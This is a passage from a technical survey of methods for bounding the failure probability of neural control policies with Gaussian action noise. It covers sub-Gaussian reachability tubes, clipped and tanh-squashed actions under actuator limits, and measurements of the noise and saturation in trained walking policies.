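|X(t) − x(t)| ≤ √(Ψ(t) · (ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ))), where Ψ(t) = σ²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2(t−1)))

Here n is the number of state variables and Ψ(t) plays the role of a variance. The constants depend on a parameter ε between 0 and 1 that the analyst may choose:

ε₁ = log(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε²

These constants come from *A New Proof of Sub-Gaussian Norm Concentration Inequality* (Liu and Chen, 2025) and improve on the original ones. For δ = 0.00001, the best choice of ε gives a radius of 5.2√Ψ in 1 dimension, 7.0√Ψ in 10 and 12.5√Ψ in 80. The exact ellipsoids of the previous section give 4.4√Ψ, 6.4√Ψ and 12.1√Ψ. The original constants give about 25√Ψ in 80 dimensions, twice the new radius.

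The new formula works best with ε near 1, whereas the old one needed a small ε. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* gives the new formula but reports ε = 1/16 for its experiments, which would make ε₂ = 512. The 1/16 is probably left over from the old formula.

The radius grows only with √log(1/δ), so very high confidence requires only a modestly larger radius. Over time, the radius levels off if L is below 1, grows like √t if L is 1, and grows exponentially if L is above 1. Linear systems attain these rates, so they can't be improved without further assumptions.

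### The proof

A simpler argument bounds the mean squared distance between the twins by nΨ(t) and then applies Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds m times its mean with probability at most 1/m. But the resulting radius grows as √(1/δ). In the running example, with truncation's budget of 0.0032, the radius would be about 10.5, ten times worse than truncation.

Exponential moments, as in the definition of sub-Gaussian noise, give bounds that grow at the right rate for linear systems. But in a nonlinear system, the mean of the noisy state X(t) drifts away from the noise-free state x(t), so the difference X(t) − x(t) no longer has mean zero and cannot be sub-Gaussian.

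The Averaged Moment Generating Function gets around this. Let Φ(v) be the average of exp(λ⟨ℓ, v⟩) over all unit vectors ℓ. The Averaged Moment Generating Function of a random vector is the expected value of Φ. In one dimension the only directions are left and right, so Φ(v) is the average of exp(λv) and exp(−λv). For L = 1, the proof runs as follows:

1. Let v(t) = X(t) − x(t). Then v(t+1) = β + w(t), where β = f(X(t)) − f(x(t)) is no longer than v(t).
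2. Φ depends only on the length of its argument and increases with it. So Φ(β) ≤ Φ(v(t)), whatever direction β points in.
3. Adding the noise multiplies the expected value of Φ by at most exp(λ²σ²/2).
4. The twins start together and Φ(0) = 1, so after t steps the expected value of Φ(v(t)) is at most exp(λ²σ²t/2).
5. Φ(v) is at least (1 − ε²)^(n/2) · exp(ελ|v|) for positive λ, so a large distance requires a large Φ. Markov's inequality makes a large Φ improbable, and the best choice of λ gives the theorem.

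For any other L, dividing both trajectories by L^t reduces the problem to this case, with noise whose size varies from step to step.

### From a single step to the whole run

The theorem covers one step at a time. To cover T steps, an analyst can replace δ with δ/T and apply the union bound. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* also proves a bound for all steps at once, using the fact that the expected value of Φ grows by at most a known factor per step. When L = 1, this means the radius that holds at the last step also holds for the entire run with the same δ.

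This second bound is loose for contracting systems. In the running example, it is more than 70,000 times too wide after the first step. The paper therefore divides the run into blocks, applies the bound within each block, and combines the blocks with the union bound. In its tests, the best block length was 19 steps for L = 0.9999 and a single step for L = 0.99. The running example contracts much faster, so the plain union bound is enough.

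### The running example

Here L = 0.8 and σ = 0.05, and √Ψ levels off at 1/12. The budget of 0.0032 over 50 steps allows 4 standard deviations at each step, as it did for truncation. The widened set then has half-width

0.2 · 0.8^t + 4 · 0.05 · √((1 − 0.64^t)/0.36)

The first term is the noise-free set and the second is the tube. The total peaks at 0.39 at step 3 and settles at 0.33, compared with 1.0 for truncation. These figures use exact normal probabilities, which we can compute because the example is linear. For general one-dimensional systems, Jafarpour and colleagues give ε₁ = 2 log 2 and ε₂ = 2, which raise the peak to 0.43 and the final value to 0.38.

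The analyst can also let the set extend to the failure line and see how small the budget can be. With the same one-dimensional constants, the tube bounds the failure probability at about 10^-28, while truncation bounds it at 0.0032. The true value is at most 3 × 10^-31.

The factor of three between the two half-widths comes from how each method adds up past noise. Let c be the factor by which the loop shrinks old deviations at each step. Truncation adds the sizes of the pushes, which gives kσ(1 + c + c² + …) = kσ/(1 − c). The tube adds their variances, which gives kσ√(1 + c² + c⁴ + …) = kσ/√(1 − c²). The ratio is

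√(1 − c²)/(1 − c) = √((1 + c)/(1 − c))

For c = 0.8 this is √(1.8/0.2) = 3. After only t steps the number under the root is smaller by a factor of (1 − c^t)/(1 + c^t), so the advantage takes time to build up in slow systems:

| c | Ratio after 50 steps | Ratio after 1,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.999 | 7.1 | 30.4 | 44.7 |
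| 1 | 7.1 | 31.6 | none |

### Fitting the noise of a Gaussian policy

The theorem applies to noise added to the state, whereas a Gaussian policy adds noise to the action. The theorem still applies if the next state is an affine function of the action, g(x) + B(x)a. Then f(x) = g(x) + B(x) · mean(x), and the noise in the state is B(x) · sigma(x) · w, which is Gaussian with mean zero. The theorem's σ must be at least the standard deviation of this noise in every direction.

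If the action affects the next state nonlinearly, opposite draws no longer have opposite effects, and the noise around the next state produced by the mean action does not average to zero. One remedy is to define f(x) as the next state averaged over the policy's draws. If the next state moves by at most K per unit of action, the deviation from this average is sub-Gaussian with σ at most K · sigma. But the reachability tool must then enclose an average over many actions, which is harder than enclosing the result of a single action.

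Sigma may also depend on the state. Jafarpour and colleagues allow this in continuous time if one upper bound on the noise holds at every state. The discrete proof works the same way because its third step uses only the noise distribution given the current state.

The tube requires a bound on sigma that holds at every state, and the earlier variant with sigma = 0.5(1 + |x|) has no such bound. The analyst can meet the requirement by capping sigma at 1, its value at the failure line. The capped system behaves like the original until the first failure, so both have the same failure probability. The tube then bounds that probability at about 3 × 10^-6 over 50 steps, whereas truncation gave no useful bound.

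A single σ makes the tube wider than necessary when the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, as when a robot has many state variables but few actuators. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (Ao, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) replaces the variance proxy with a matrix, which can describe a different spread in each direction. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) also bounds how far the state moves towards a flat boundary, which suits a limit on a single quantity such as height. Both papers treat linear systems, so neither result applies directly to a neural policy.

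### Finding the constant for a loop with a network

The easiest way to get L is to multiply bounds on the network's layers and combine the product with a bound on the dynamics, but the resulting L can be too large to give a useful bound. In the running example, the policy's constant is 2, so this calculation gives L = 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 instead of 0.8. This is the same error as in the careless interval analysis of this example. With L = 1.2, the widened set crosses the failure line at step 7, and its half-width is about 2,700 by step 50.

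Smaller errors also matter. At the same budget, the half-width after 50 steps depends on the value of L that the analyst can prove:

| Proven L | Half-width after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.41 |

Above about 0.98, the tube is wider than the truncated set. Truncation does not need a Lipschitz constant, since it can use any method of enclosing the next states, including linear bounds on the network, so it may give the better guarantee for a policy whose L is hard to bound.

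*Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that a constant valid over the whole state space can be hard to find or far too large. If the safe region is convex, a constant valid inside it is enough. As with capping sigma, this works because what the system does after its first failure is irrelevant.

The choice of distance also matters, as Jafarpour and colleagues show for an inverted pendulum under linear feedback. With ordinary distance, the tightest bound that holds at all angles allows nearby trajectories to separate at a rate of 7.6 per unit of time, which would make the tube useless within seconds. They used semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, to find a weighted distance in which trajectories converge at a rate of 0.5.

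That search relied on the simple form of the pendulum's equations. With a network in the loop, the analyst has to bound the derivative of the whole loop over a region. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) verifies contraction when both the controller and the weighted distance are neural networks, and demonstrates this on an inverted pendulum. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses standard tools for bounding networks, and criticises earlier methods for relying on sampling or overly conservative bounds. Both papers train the controller to make the loop contract, whereas a policy trained only for reward may not produce contraction in any distance an analyst can find.

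### Experiments

None of the experiments with the tube used a neural controller. The main ones were:

| System | State variables | Controller | Confidence | Simulated runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | linear feedback | 99.9% | 2,000 | Jafarpour and colleagues |
| Linear system, L = 0.93 | 2 | none | 99.9% | 5,000 | *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* |
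| Market price model | 2 | none | 99.9% | 2,000 | *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* |
| Fixed-wing drone | 4 | path-following law | 99.99% | 2,000 | *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* |
| Wheeled vehicle among obstacles | 3 | steering law | 99.9% | 5,000 | *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* |
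| Three masses joined by springs | 6 | model predictive control | 99.8% | 3,000 | *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* |

Only the linear system has a direct comparison with worst-case analysis. After 15 steps, the worst-case radius calculated from the formulas is about four times the tube's radius.

The other comparisons are with older bounds based on mean squared distance. For the three masses, the controller had to plan so that noise would not push the system past its safety limits. With the older bound, it found no plan for failure probabilities below 4%, but with the tube it worked at 0.2%. *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets the contraction rate and the weighted distance change over time. Its method was used to plan a path among obstacles for a simulated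 vertical take-off aircraft at 99.99% confidence. The tube's radius was at most 0.54, compared with more than 10 for the older method, and all 10,000 simulated flights avoided the obstacles.

For the drone and the aircraft, the researchers estimated the constants from samples instead of proving them, so the stated confidence holds only if those estimates are right. The simulations cannot confirm that they are, because even if all 2,000 drone runs stay inside the tube, they show only that the failure probability is likely below about 0.15%, 15 times the 0.01% that the tube is meant to guarantee.

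## Clipping and tanh squashing: bounded actions, but not yet a useful reachable set

Most machines can't execute every action a Gaussian policy might draw, because a motor has a maximum torque and a valve can only open so far. Truncation and the tube don't account for these limits, since both assume that the system receives exactly the action drawn. On such machines, the policy draws a latent action u, which a fixed function turns into an executed action a within the actuator limits. Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Squashing smoothly compresses the whole real line into the allowed range, usually with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh.

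Clipping and tanh squashing both make the reachable set bounded, since a bounded action can move the state only so far in one step. But a set computed from the actuator limits alone does not depend on the policy and is usually too large to prove anything. The analyst therefore still has to truncate the latent noise, though the limits cap how far a draw beyond the cutoff can move the state.

In this section the running example has actuator limits of −1 and 1:

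x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 a(t), where a(t) = clip(u(t)) or tanh(u(t)), and u(t) = −2x(t) + 0.5 w(t)

### Clipping puts probability on the limits

Clipping turns every latent action above 1 into exactly 1, so the executed action equals 1 with positive probability. A single value with positive probability is an atom. Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Marginal Policy Gradients*, describe the result as a mixture of a continuous distribution and point masses. If the latent action has density f and cumulative distribution F, the executed action has

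- probability F(−1) of being exactly −1,
- density f(a) between −1 and 1,
- probability 1 − F(1) of being exactly 1.

At x = 0 in the running example, each atom has a probability of 2.3%. At x = 0.6 the latent mean is −1.2, so 66% of draws produce −1 and about five in a million produce 1.

A clipped Gaussian differs from the truncated Gaussian described earlier, which spreads the removed probability over the whole allowed range. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, point out that a clipped Gaussian can have several peaks, while a truncated Gaussian has only one. A clipped policy can choose a limit with high probability just by moving its mean past that limit, whereas a truncated policy has to become almost deterministic to do the same.

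One can also treat clipping as part of the system. Ciosek and Whiteson (2018), in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, define new dynamics that accept any real action and clip it internally:

p′(next state | u, x) = p(next state | clip(u), x)

The policy is then an ordinary Gaussian again, and any method for Gaussian policies applies if it can handle the new dynamics. Truncation can handle them, but the tube is harder to apply because the next state is no longer an affine function of the Gaussian draw.

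The atoms also matter in training. A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the network using the log-density of each sampled action. If the policy draws 1.7 and the system receives 1, the usual algorithm still uses the density at 1.7. Fujita and Maeda replace it with the log-probability of the atom, which is the same for every draw beyond that limit. They prove that the gradient estimate stays unbiased and that its variance falls for Gaussian policies. They tested the change with PPO and TRPO on ten simulated control tasks, training 50 times per combination. By the p-values they report, it significantly improved learning over a million steps on seven tasks for PPO and four for TRPO, although their text gives three and seven. Eisenach and colleagues later proved a stronger variance result that doesn't require independent action components. The verification problem stays the same because the deployed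 policy is still a clipped Gaussian.

The size of the atoms can depend on the training objective. In *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a Gaussian to a target distribution concentrated near the lower limit of −1. The common Kullback–Leibler divergence put much of the Gaussian's probability below −1. The symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence put less there and gave roughly twice the reward after clipping.

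### Tanh squashing and its density

*D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls a Gaussian followed by tanh the most common action distribution for continuous control. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used training algorithm, derives its density by the change-of-variables formula. For one action dimension,

p(a) = f(u) / (1 − tanh²(u)), where u = artanh(a)

The denominator is the slope of tanh at u. Where the slope is small, tanh packs many latent values into a short range of executed actions, which raises the density. With several independent dimensions, the log-density is

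log p(a) = Σ [log f(u_i) − log(1 − tanh²(u_i))]

To allow action limits other than −1 and 1, *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses a = A tanh(u) + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a vector. If A is diagonal, each factor in the density's denominator is multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of A.

A squashed Gaussian has no atoms and never quite reaches the limits. At x = 0 in the running example, the executed action exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.16%, compared with 3.6% under clipping.

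Training needs this density, but reachability analysis does not. Tanh is increasing, so the probability that the executed action lies in an interval equals the probability that the latent action lies in the corresponding latent interval. An analyst can therefore do all the probability calculations with the original Gaussian.

This convenience depends on the latent distribution being Gaussian. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) trains diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually transforming noise and can have other latent distributions. It recommends squashing with the error function, erf, instead of tanh. If the executed action's density is smooth and stays above zero at the limits, the latent distribution has sub-Gaussian tails under erf but heavier, exponential tails under tanh. For example, if the executed action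 is uniform between −1 and 1, leaving out a probability of 0.00001 requires a latent cut-off of about 6.1 under tanh and 3.1 under erf.

Eisenach and colleagues study games in which the action is a direction, and they bound it by dividing the latent vector by its length. This normalization is awkward for reachability analysis because it is discontinuous at zero. If the set of latent vectors surrounds zero, the set of executed actions contains every direction.

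### The full action range

Actuator limits keep every executed action between −1 and 1, so we can compute a reachable set without analyzing the network, by allowing any action in that range at every step. If this set avoids the unsafe states, safety is guaranteed with probability one, because no sampled action can lead to an executed action outside the range.

In the running example, the half-width of this set starts at 0.2 and grows by 0.1 per step, so it reaches 0.9 at step 7 and touches the failure line at step 8. The policy is therefore certain to be safe for seven steps, but so is every other policy with the same actuator, including one that always pushes away from zero.

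Everett and colleagues use the same idea in reverse. Their backreachable set contains every state from which some allowed action leads to a given target. They compute this set from the actuator limits, then bound the network only within that set to find where the actual policy leads from there.

Full-range analysis can be enough when the system is stable by itself and its actuators are weak. If friction changed the dynamics of the running example to x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.1 a(t), the half-width would approach 0.5 and no policy could cause a failure. The original example has no friction, and its stability comes entirely from the policy. Even with actuator limits, it fails with probability 1 because enough consecutive pushes in one direction will eventually occur.

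### Why the latent noise still needs a cut-off

To use the policy's pull towards zero, the analyst has to restrict w to values between −k and k. The actuator limits then make little difference to the reachable set.

Let h be either clip or tanh. Both functions are increasing, have a slope of at most 1, and map 0 to 0. The next state, x + 0.1 h(−2x + 0.5w), therefore increases with both x and w. The largest next state comes from the right edge of the current set and the largest draw, so the half-width follows

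r(t+1) = r(t) + 0.1 h(−2r(t) + 0.5k)

The set stops growing when the last term is zero. This happens when −2r + 0.5k = 0, so the limit is r = 0.25k for both functions, as it was with no actuator limits. Clipping and squashing slow the growth but don't change where it ends:

| Noise kept | No actuator limits | Clipped | Squashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | stays below 0.75 | stays below 0.75 | stays below 0.75 |
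| k = 4 | stays below 1 | stays below 1 | stays below 1 |
| k = 5 | crosses at step 7 | crosses at step 9 | crosses at step 10 |
| all | infinite at step 1 | touches at step 8 | touches at step 8 |

When k is 5.6 or more, the clipped set is the same as the full-range set until it touches the failure line. The largest safe cut-off over 50 steps is still about 4, so plain truncation gives the same bound of 0.0032.

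### Enclosing a clipped action

The recursion above relies on knowing that the next state increases with x and w. A general tool has to enclose the function that maps the latent action to the executed action, and the enclosure can easily lose the benefit of the cut-off.

Clipping is piecewise linear, so a network can compute it exactly with two rectified linear units. Writing ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0,

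clip(u) = ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1

Everett and colleagues append a nested version to the policy network, which for these limits is

clip(u) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(u + 1))

Both formulas are exact for a single value of u, but for a range of values the linear bounds on the added ReLUs make the set larger, as Everett and colleagues warn. They advise giving each added ReLU a linear lower bound of slope zero so that the resulting bounds never exceed the actuator limits.

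In the running example at k = 3, the latent action from the starting interval ranges from −1.9 to 1.9 and crosses both limits, so each added ReLU can be on or off. With zero-slope lower lines, the bounds reduce to −1 ≤ a ≤ 1. These bounds give the full-range set, which touches the failure line at step 8, even though the exact set never reaches 0.75. The tightest single pair of lines around the clip function gives a smaller set, but it still crosses the failure line at step 14.

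Splitting each step into cases removes this error. To bound the largest next state, consider whether u is below −1:

- If it is, the executed action is −1 and the state moves left by 0.1.
- If it isn't, the executed action is at most u, so the next state is at most 0.8x + 0.05w.

Each case is linear, and together they give the correct limit of 0.25k.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, build such cases into the set itself. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with additional binary generators, each multiplied by either −1 or 1, so it can represent a union of separate pieces. They prove that a hybrid zonotope can represent the input-output relation of a ReLU network exactly. Each ReLU adds six ordinary generators, one binary generator and five equality constraints. Clipping takes two ReLUs per actuator, so it adds twice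 as many of each.

Checking the set requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which can be slow when there are many binary generators. The method also assumes linear system dynamics and a deterministic policy. With a fixed sigma, an analyst could add the truncated noise as another bounded input.

### Enclosing tanh, sigma and their product with the noise

No finite number of linear pieces reproduces tanh exactly, so a squashed policy always needs an approximation. For linear bounds on a latent interval from l to m, the upper and lower lines depend on the curvature:

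- If the interval lies above zero, tanh is concave there. The straight line between the endpoints is a lower bound, and any tangent is an upper bound.
- If it lies below zero, tanh is convex and the two roles swap.
- If it contains zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at some point to the right of zero. If there is no such point within the interval, the line between the endpoints serves instead. The lower line is the mirror image of this construction.

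The gap between the lines shrinks roughly with the square of the interval's width, so halving an interval reduces the error about fourfold.

The standard deviation usually needs an enclosure too. The network in *D2 Actor Critic* outputs the logarithm of sigma, and the policy takes its exponential to make sigma positive. The exponential is convex, so the line between the endpoints bounds it from above and a tangent bounds it from below. Any error in the logarithm becomes a multiplicative error in sigma. In the running example, sigma is 0.5 and log sigma is about −0.69. If a tool could bound log sigma only to within 0.2, its upper bound on sigma would be 0.61. At k = 3 the limiting half-width would rise from 0.75 to 0.92, and at k = 4 the set would cross the failure line.

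The policy then multiplies sigma by the noise w, and both are uncertain. Suppose sigma lies within d of a central value s. Then

sigma · w = s · w + (sigma − s) · w

The first term is linear in w, and the second is at most dk in size. This is easy to compute, but it ignores how sigma depends on the state. Linear bounds on the product can keep some of that dependence, for example

sigma · w ≤ s₂w + k(s₂ − sigma)
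sigma · w ≤ s₁w + k(sigma − s₁)

where sigma lies between s₁ and s₂. Everett and colleagues treat products of state variables in the dynamics by introducing a new variable for each product and solving a semidefinite program. The same technique could cover sigma · w.

A squashed policy with state-dependent noise thus requires the tool to approximate the exponential, the product and tanh after the network's last layer. A clipped policy requires only the first two approximations if the tool handles the ReLUs exactly.

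### How actuator limits reduce the tail charge

When actions are unbounded, truncation requires counting every draw beyond the cut-off as a failure, because one such draw could move the state any distance. With actuator limits, such a draw moves the state in the running example by at most 0.1, so a single one is harmless if the state has a safety margin of more than 0.1.

Call a step with |w| > 3 a tail event, and any other step ordinary. The claim is that failure requires at least three tail events:

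1. On an ordinary step, let r be the larger of |x| and 0.75. Since the next state increases with x and w, it is at most r + 0.1 h(−2r + 1.5).
2. Because r is at least 0.75, the number inside h is zero or negative. So h is at most zero and the next state is at most r. By symmetry it is at least −r.
3. An ordinary step therefore never takes the state beyond 0.75, or further out if it is already beyond 0.75.
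4. A tail event increases |x| by at most 0.1.
5. The state starts within 0.2 of zero. After n tail events, |x| is at most 0.75 + 0.1n, which is 0.95 for n = 2.

The draws are independent, so the number of tail events in 50 steps follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.0027 per step. The probability of three or more tail events is 0.00035, about a ninth of the 0.0032 from plain truncation. The proof holds for both clipping and tanh.

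A different cut-off gives a better bound. Raising k makes tail events rarer, but it also enlarges the ordinary set and leaves room for fewer of them:

| Tail events needed for failure | Cut-off just below | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.0032 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.00012 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.00013 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.0014 |

The bound falls much further if the threshold for an extreme draw depends on the state. Moving right from x requires a positive latent action, and therefore a draw above 4x. A run that fails at the right-hand line moves by at most 0.1 per step, so it first passes 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 on five different steps. Those steps start at or above 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively, so they require draws above 2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6, in that order. The probabilities of these five draws multiply to 5.2 × 10^-14, and there are about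 2.1 million ways to choose five steps out of 50. Counting both failure lines, the failure probability is at most about 2 × 10^-7.

That last argument is easy because the state is a single number. The simpler count works for any system with bounded actions, using one reachable set for each number of tail events:

1. Let R₀(t) be the ordinary truncated set, and let R_j(t) enclose every state reachable at step t with at most j tail events. At the start, all these sets equal the set of possible starting states.
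2. Compute R₀(t+1) from R₀(t) with the truncated noise.
3. For j ≥ 1, compute R_j(t+1) so that it encloses the states reached from R_j(t) with the truncated noise, and those reached from R_(j−1)(t) with any action within the actuator limits.
4. If R₀ to R_n all avoid the unsafe states up to step T, failure requires at least n + 1 tail events.

The failure probability is then at most the binomial probability of n + 1 or more tail events in T steps. The analysis takes about n + 1 times as much computation as plain truncation, plus the full-range steps. Without actuator limits, R₁ would be infinite after one step.

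The advantage shrinks over long horizons, because the number of ways to choose three steps grows with the cube of the horizon. Over 500 steps, the best bound from counting tail events is 0.011, compared with 0.032 for plain truncation. Over 5,000 steps, counting gives no improvement. The count treats three tail events a thousand steps apart as if they were consecutive, although the state has plenty of time to return between them. Under clipping, each ordinary step reduces any excess over 0.75 by at least a fifth.

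### Saturation weakens the tube

An actuator at its limit cannot respond to further changes in the state, which weakens the contraction that the tube depends on. At x = 1 in the clipped example, the executed action is −1 in about 98% of draws, so two states near x = 1 receive almost the same action and hardly approach each other.

Because the limits make the next state a nonlinear function of the draw, the analyst has to use the averaged loop described earlier. Its Lipschitz constant over the whole safe region is 0.995, compared with 0.8 without actuator limits. With the budget of 0.0032, the tube has a half-width of about 1.4 after 50 steps, which is too wide to prove safety.

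A smaller region gives a better constant, because saturation is rarer near zero. With a single constant for states within 0.55 of zero, the tube bounds the failure probability at about 0.006. That is far above the 10^-28 it gives without actuator limits, and worse than the bound from counting tail events. The bound without limits was so low because the contraction was strong and uniform, which is no longer true under saturation.

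### When the mean lies far outside the limits

Clipping and squashing differ most when the policy's latent mean is well beyond a limit. With sigma = 0.5 and k = 4, the latent action stays within 2 of its mean. The executed actions then span the following widths:

| Latent mean | Latent range | Width after clipping | Width after tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| −1 | −3 to 1 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
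| −2 | −4 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −3 | −5 to −1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| −4 | −6 to −2 | 0 | 0.036 |
| −5 | −7 to −3 | 0 | 0.005 |

If the mean is at least k standard deviations below the lower limit, clipping gives exactly −1 for every draw the analysis keeps. The policy is then deterministic apart from the discarded tails, so ordinary reachability analysis needs no allowance for noise at that step. Tanh leaves a little variation, which becomes negligible as the mean moves further from zero.

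When the mean is below −1, clipping also removes the need to count the lower tail, because a draw far below the mean still produces −1. Only large upward draws can change the action, so at k = 4 the tail mass for that step halves from 0.000063 to 0.000032. Under tanh, the analyst can get the same reduction by enclosing the lower tail in the small interval between −1 and the lowest squashed value kept.

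The flatness of clipping beyond the limits helps verification but can hinder training. Ciosek and Whiteson show that if all the sampled actions lie beyond a limit, they have the same effect and so don't indicate which way to move the mean. The policy then has to wait for a rare sample inside the limits. They suggest using a strictly increasing squashing function, whose output always changes at least slightly with the latent action. They also suggest increasing the exploration noise where the estimated value is flat across actions, but this could undo the benefit for verification if the deployed policy kept that noise. For example, with a latent mean of −3 and k = 4, raising sigma from 0.5 to 1 widens the latent range from [−5, −1] to [−7, 1], so the executed action can take any value from −1 to 1 instead of only −1.

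How much of this applies in practice depends on how often trained policies saturate, which has to be measured. The running example never reaches the fully saturated case at k = 4, because its latent mean stays between −2 and 2 throughout the safe region.

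## An 80-muscle walking policy: how much noise trained policies carry, and why the mean action is no substitute

*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a trained policy saturates and how much noise it carries, using a simulated walker with 80 muscles. The trained policy holds most muscles near a limit most of the time, but its noise is so strong that the whole actuator range usually remains reachable even when the noise is cut off at four sigma. Verifying only the mean action avoids the noise, but the result may not apply to the policy that samples its actions. One version of the walker earned a total reward of 13,829 with noise and 899 without it.

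### The walker

The task uses MyoLeg, a simulated musculoskeletal model. The policy sends each muscle 250 commands a second, each between 0 and 1, and earns reward for matching a recorded human walk of about 1.2 metres per second. An episode lasts at most 1,000 time steps, or four seconds, and ends early if the pelvis drops or the body tilts too far.

He et al. trained the policy with PPO. The network computes 80 latent means from the state. Each muscle also has a learned sigma that is the same in every state. This simplifies verification, because the analyst can read sigma from the trained parameters instead of bounding it over a set of states.

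In the first version, the simulator clipped the latent actions to the permitted interval. After training, 89.07% of executed actions were within 5% of a limit. To separate the effects of the mean and the noise, He and colleagues recalculated this share on the same states:

- With the learned means and no noise, it was 83.83%.
- With the learned noise and every mean moved to 0.5, it was 77.51%.

Either cause is therefore enough to keep the muscles near their limits. Of the latent means, 82.12% lay outside the permitted interval altogether.

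The muscle model does not explain this. Removing the simulated delay between a command and the muscle's activation left the share of actions near a limit at 87%. However, a policy that drove the same skeleton with 14 motors had only about 10% of its actions near a limit. The motor policy's sigma was about 0.2 on a range of width 2, so if the mean is at the center, a cut-off four sigma on either side covers 81% of the range.

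### How the training bonus sets the noise level

PPO often includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the action distribution is, so that the policy keeps exploring. The usual choice is the entropy of the latent Gaussian:

H(u) = Σ (log σ_i + ½ log(2πe))

This formula does not contain the mean, so the bonus does nothing to keep the means inside the actuator limits. It only pushes every log σ_i upwards with constant strength.

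With tanh squashing, training can use the entropy of the executed action instead, as *Soft Actor-Critic* does. For a = (tanh(u) + 1)/2, this adds the expected logarithm of the slope:

H(a) = H(u) + Σ E[log(da_i/du_i)]

The slope is small far from zero, so the new term penalises extreme latent actions. Its effect on training follows from the derivatives:

∂H(a)/∂μ_i = −2 E[tanh(u_i)]
∂H(a)/∂(log σ_i) = 1 − 2σ_i² E[1 − tanh²(u_i)]

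The bonus pulls every mean towards zero. At a mean of zero, it discourages further noise once sigma exceeds about 0.9.

He and colleagues trained three tanh versions of the walker: one with a bonus for latent entropy, one with a bonus for executed entropy, and one with no entropy bonus. They trained each version three times, for 145 million steps per run. They repeated the comparison on Dog-Stand, in which a simulated dog with 38 actuators has to stay standing, using separate training code and three million steps.

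The last column below gives the share of the actuator range that remains when the noise stays within four standard deviations. It is calculated from the average sigma and the average size of the latent mean, and does not come from the study.

| Task | Entropy bonus | Sigma | Size of latent mean | Actions near a limit | Range left at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyoLeg | latent | 2.42 | 2.14 | 71.42% | 100% |
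| MyoLeg | none | 0.50 | 1.04 | 29.76% | 87% |
| MyoLeg | executed | 0.56 | 0.72 | 18.83% | 95% |
| Dog-Stand | latent | 0.85 | 1.30 | 45.57% | 98% |
| Dog-Stand | none | 0.27 | 0.96 | 23.64% | 54% |
| Dog-Stand | executed | 0.40 | 0.49 | 5.26% | 89% |

Policies trained with the executed-entropy bonus took the fewest actions near a limit in both tasks. But policies trained without a bonus have smaller action sets, because they have less noise and their means lie further from the center, where tanh is flatter. An analyst should therefore not look for central means.

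In Dog-Stand, He and colleagues also tried penalising the squared latent mean directly, with no entropy bonus. The means ended up about as central as with executed entropy, but sigma fell to 0.22, which would leave 63% of the range at four sigma. The return was 465, against 594 for executed entropy. With three training runs per version, they treat differences in return as descriptive.

These results may not carry over to other kinds of policy. Both tasks used PPO with a sigma that does not depend on the state, and both ran only in simulation.

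### What a cut-off leaves of the clipped policy

The clipped walker has a sigma of about 2.2 on an interval of width 1. This sigma is a geometric average over the muscles, and He and colleagues did no reachability analysis, so the following calculation is only a rough guide.

At k = 4 the latent action can be up to 8.9 away from its mean, so the executed action can take any value from 0 to 1 unless the mean is below about −7.9 or above 8.9. Some means may lie that far out, but probably only a minority. Such a mean would put practically all of a muscle's actions on one limit, and with the learned means 87.89% of actions sit exactly on a limit, compared with 75.61% when every mean is at 0.5.

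Lowering the cut-off k does not solve the problem, because it leaves out too many draws. Confining a muscle with a central mean to half its range would require k = 0.11, which leaves out 91% of the draws. For the executed-entropy walker, a typical muscle is confined to half its range at k = 1.4, which still leaves out 15% of the draws for each muscle at each step.

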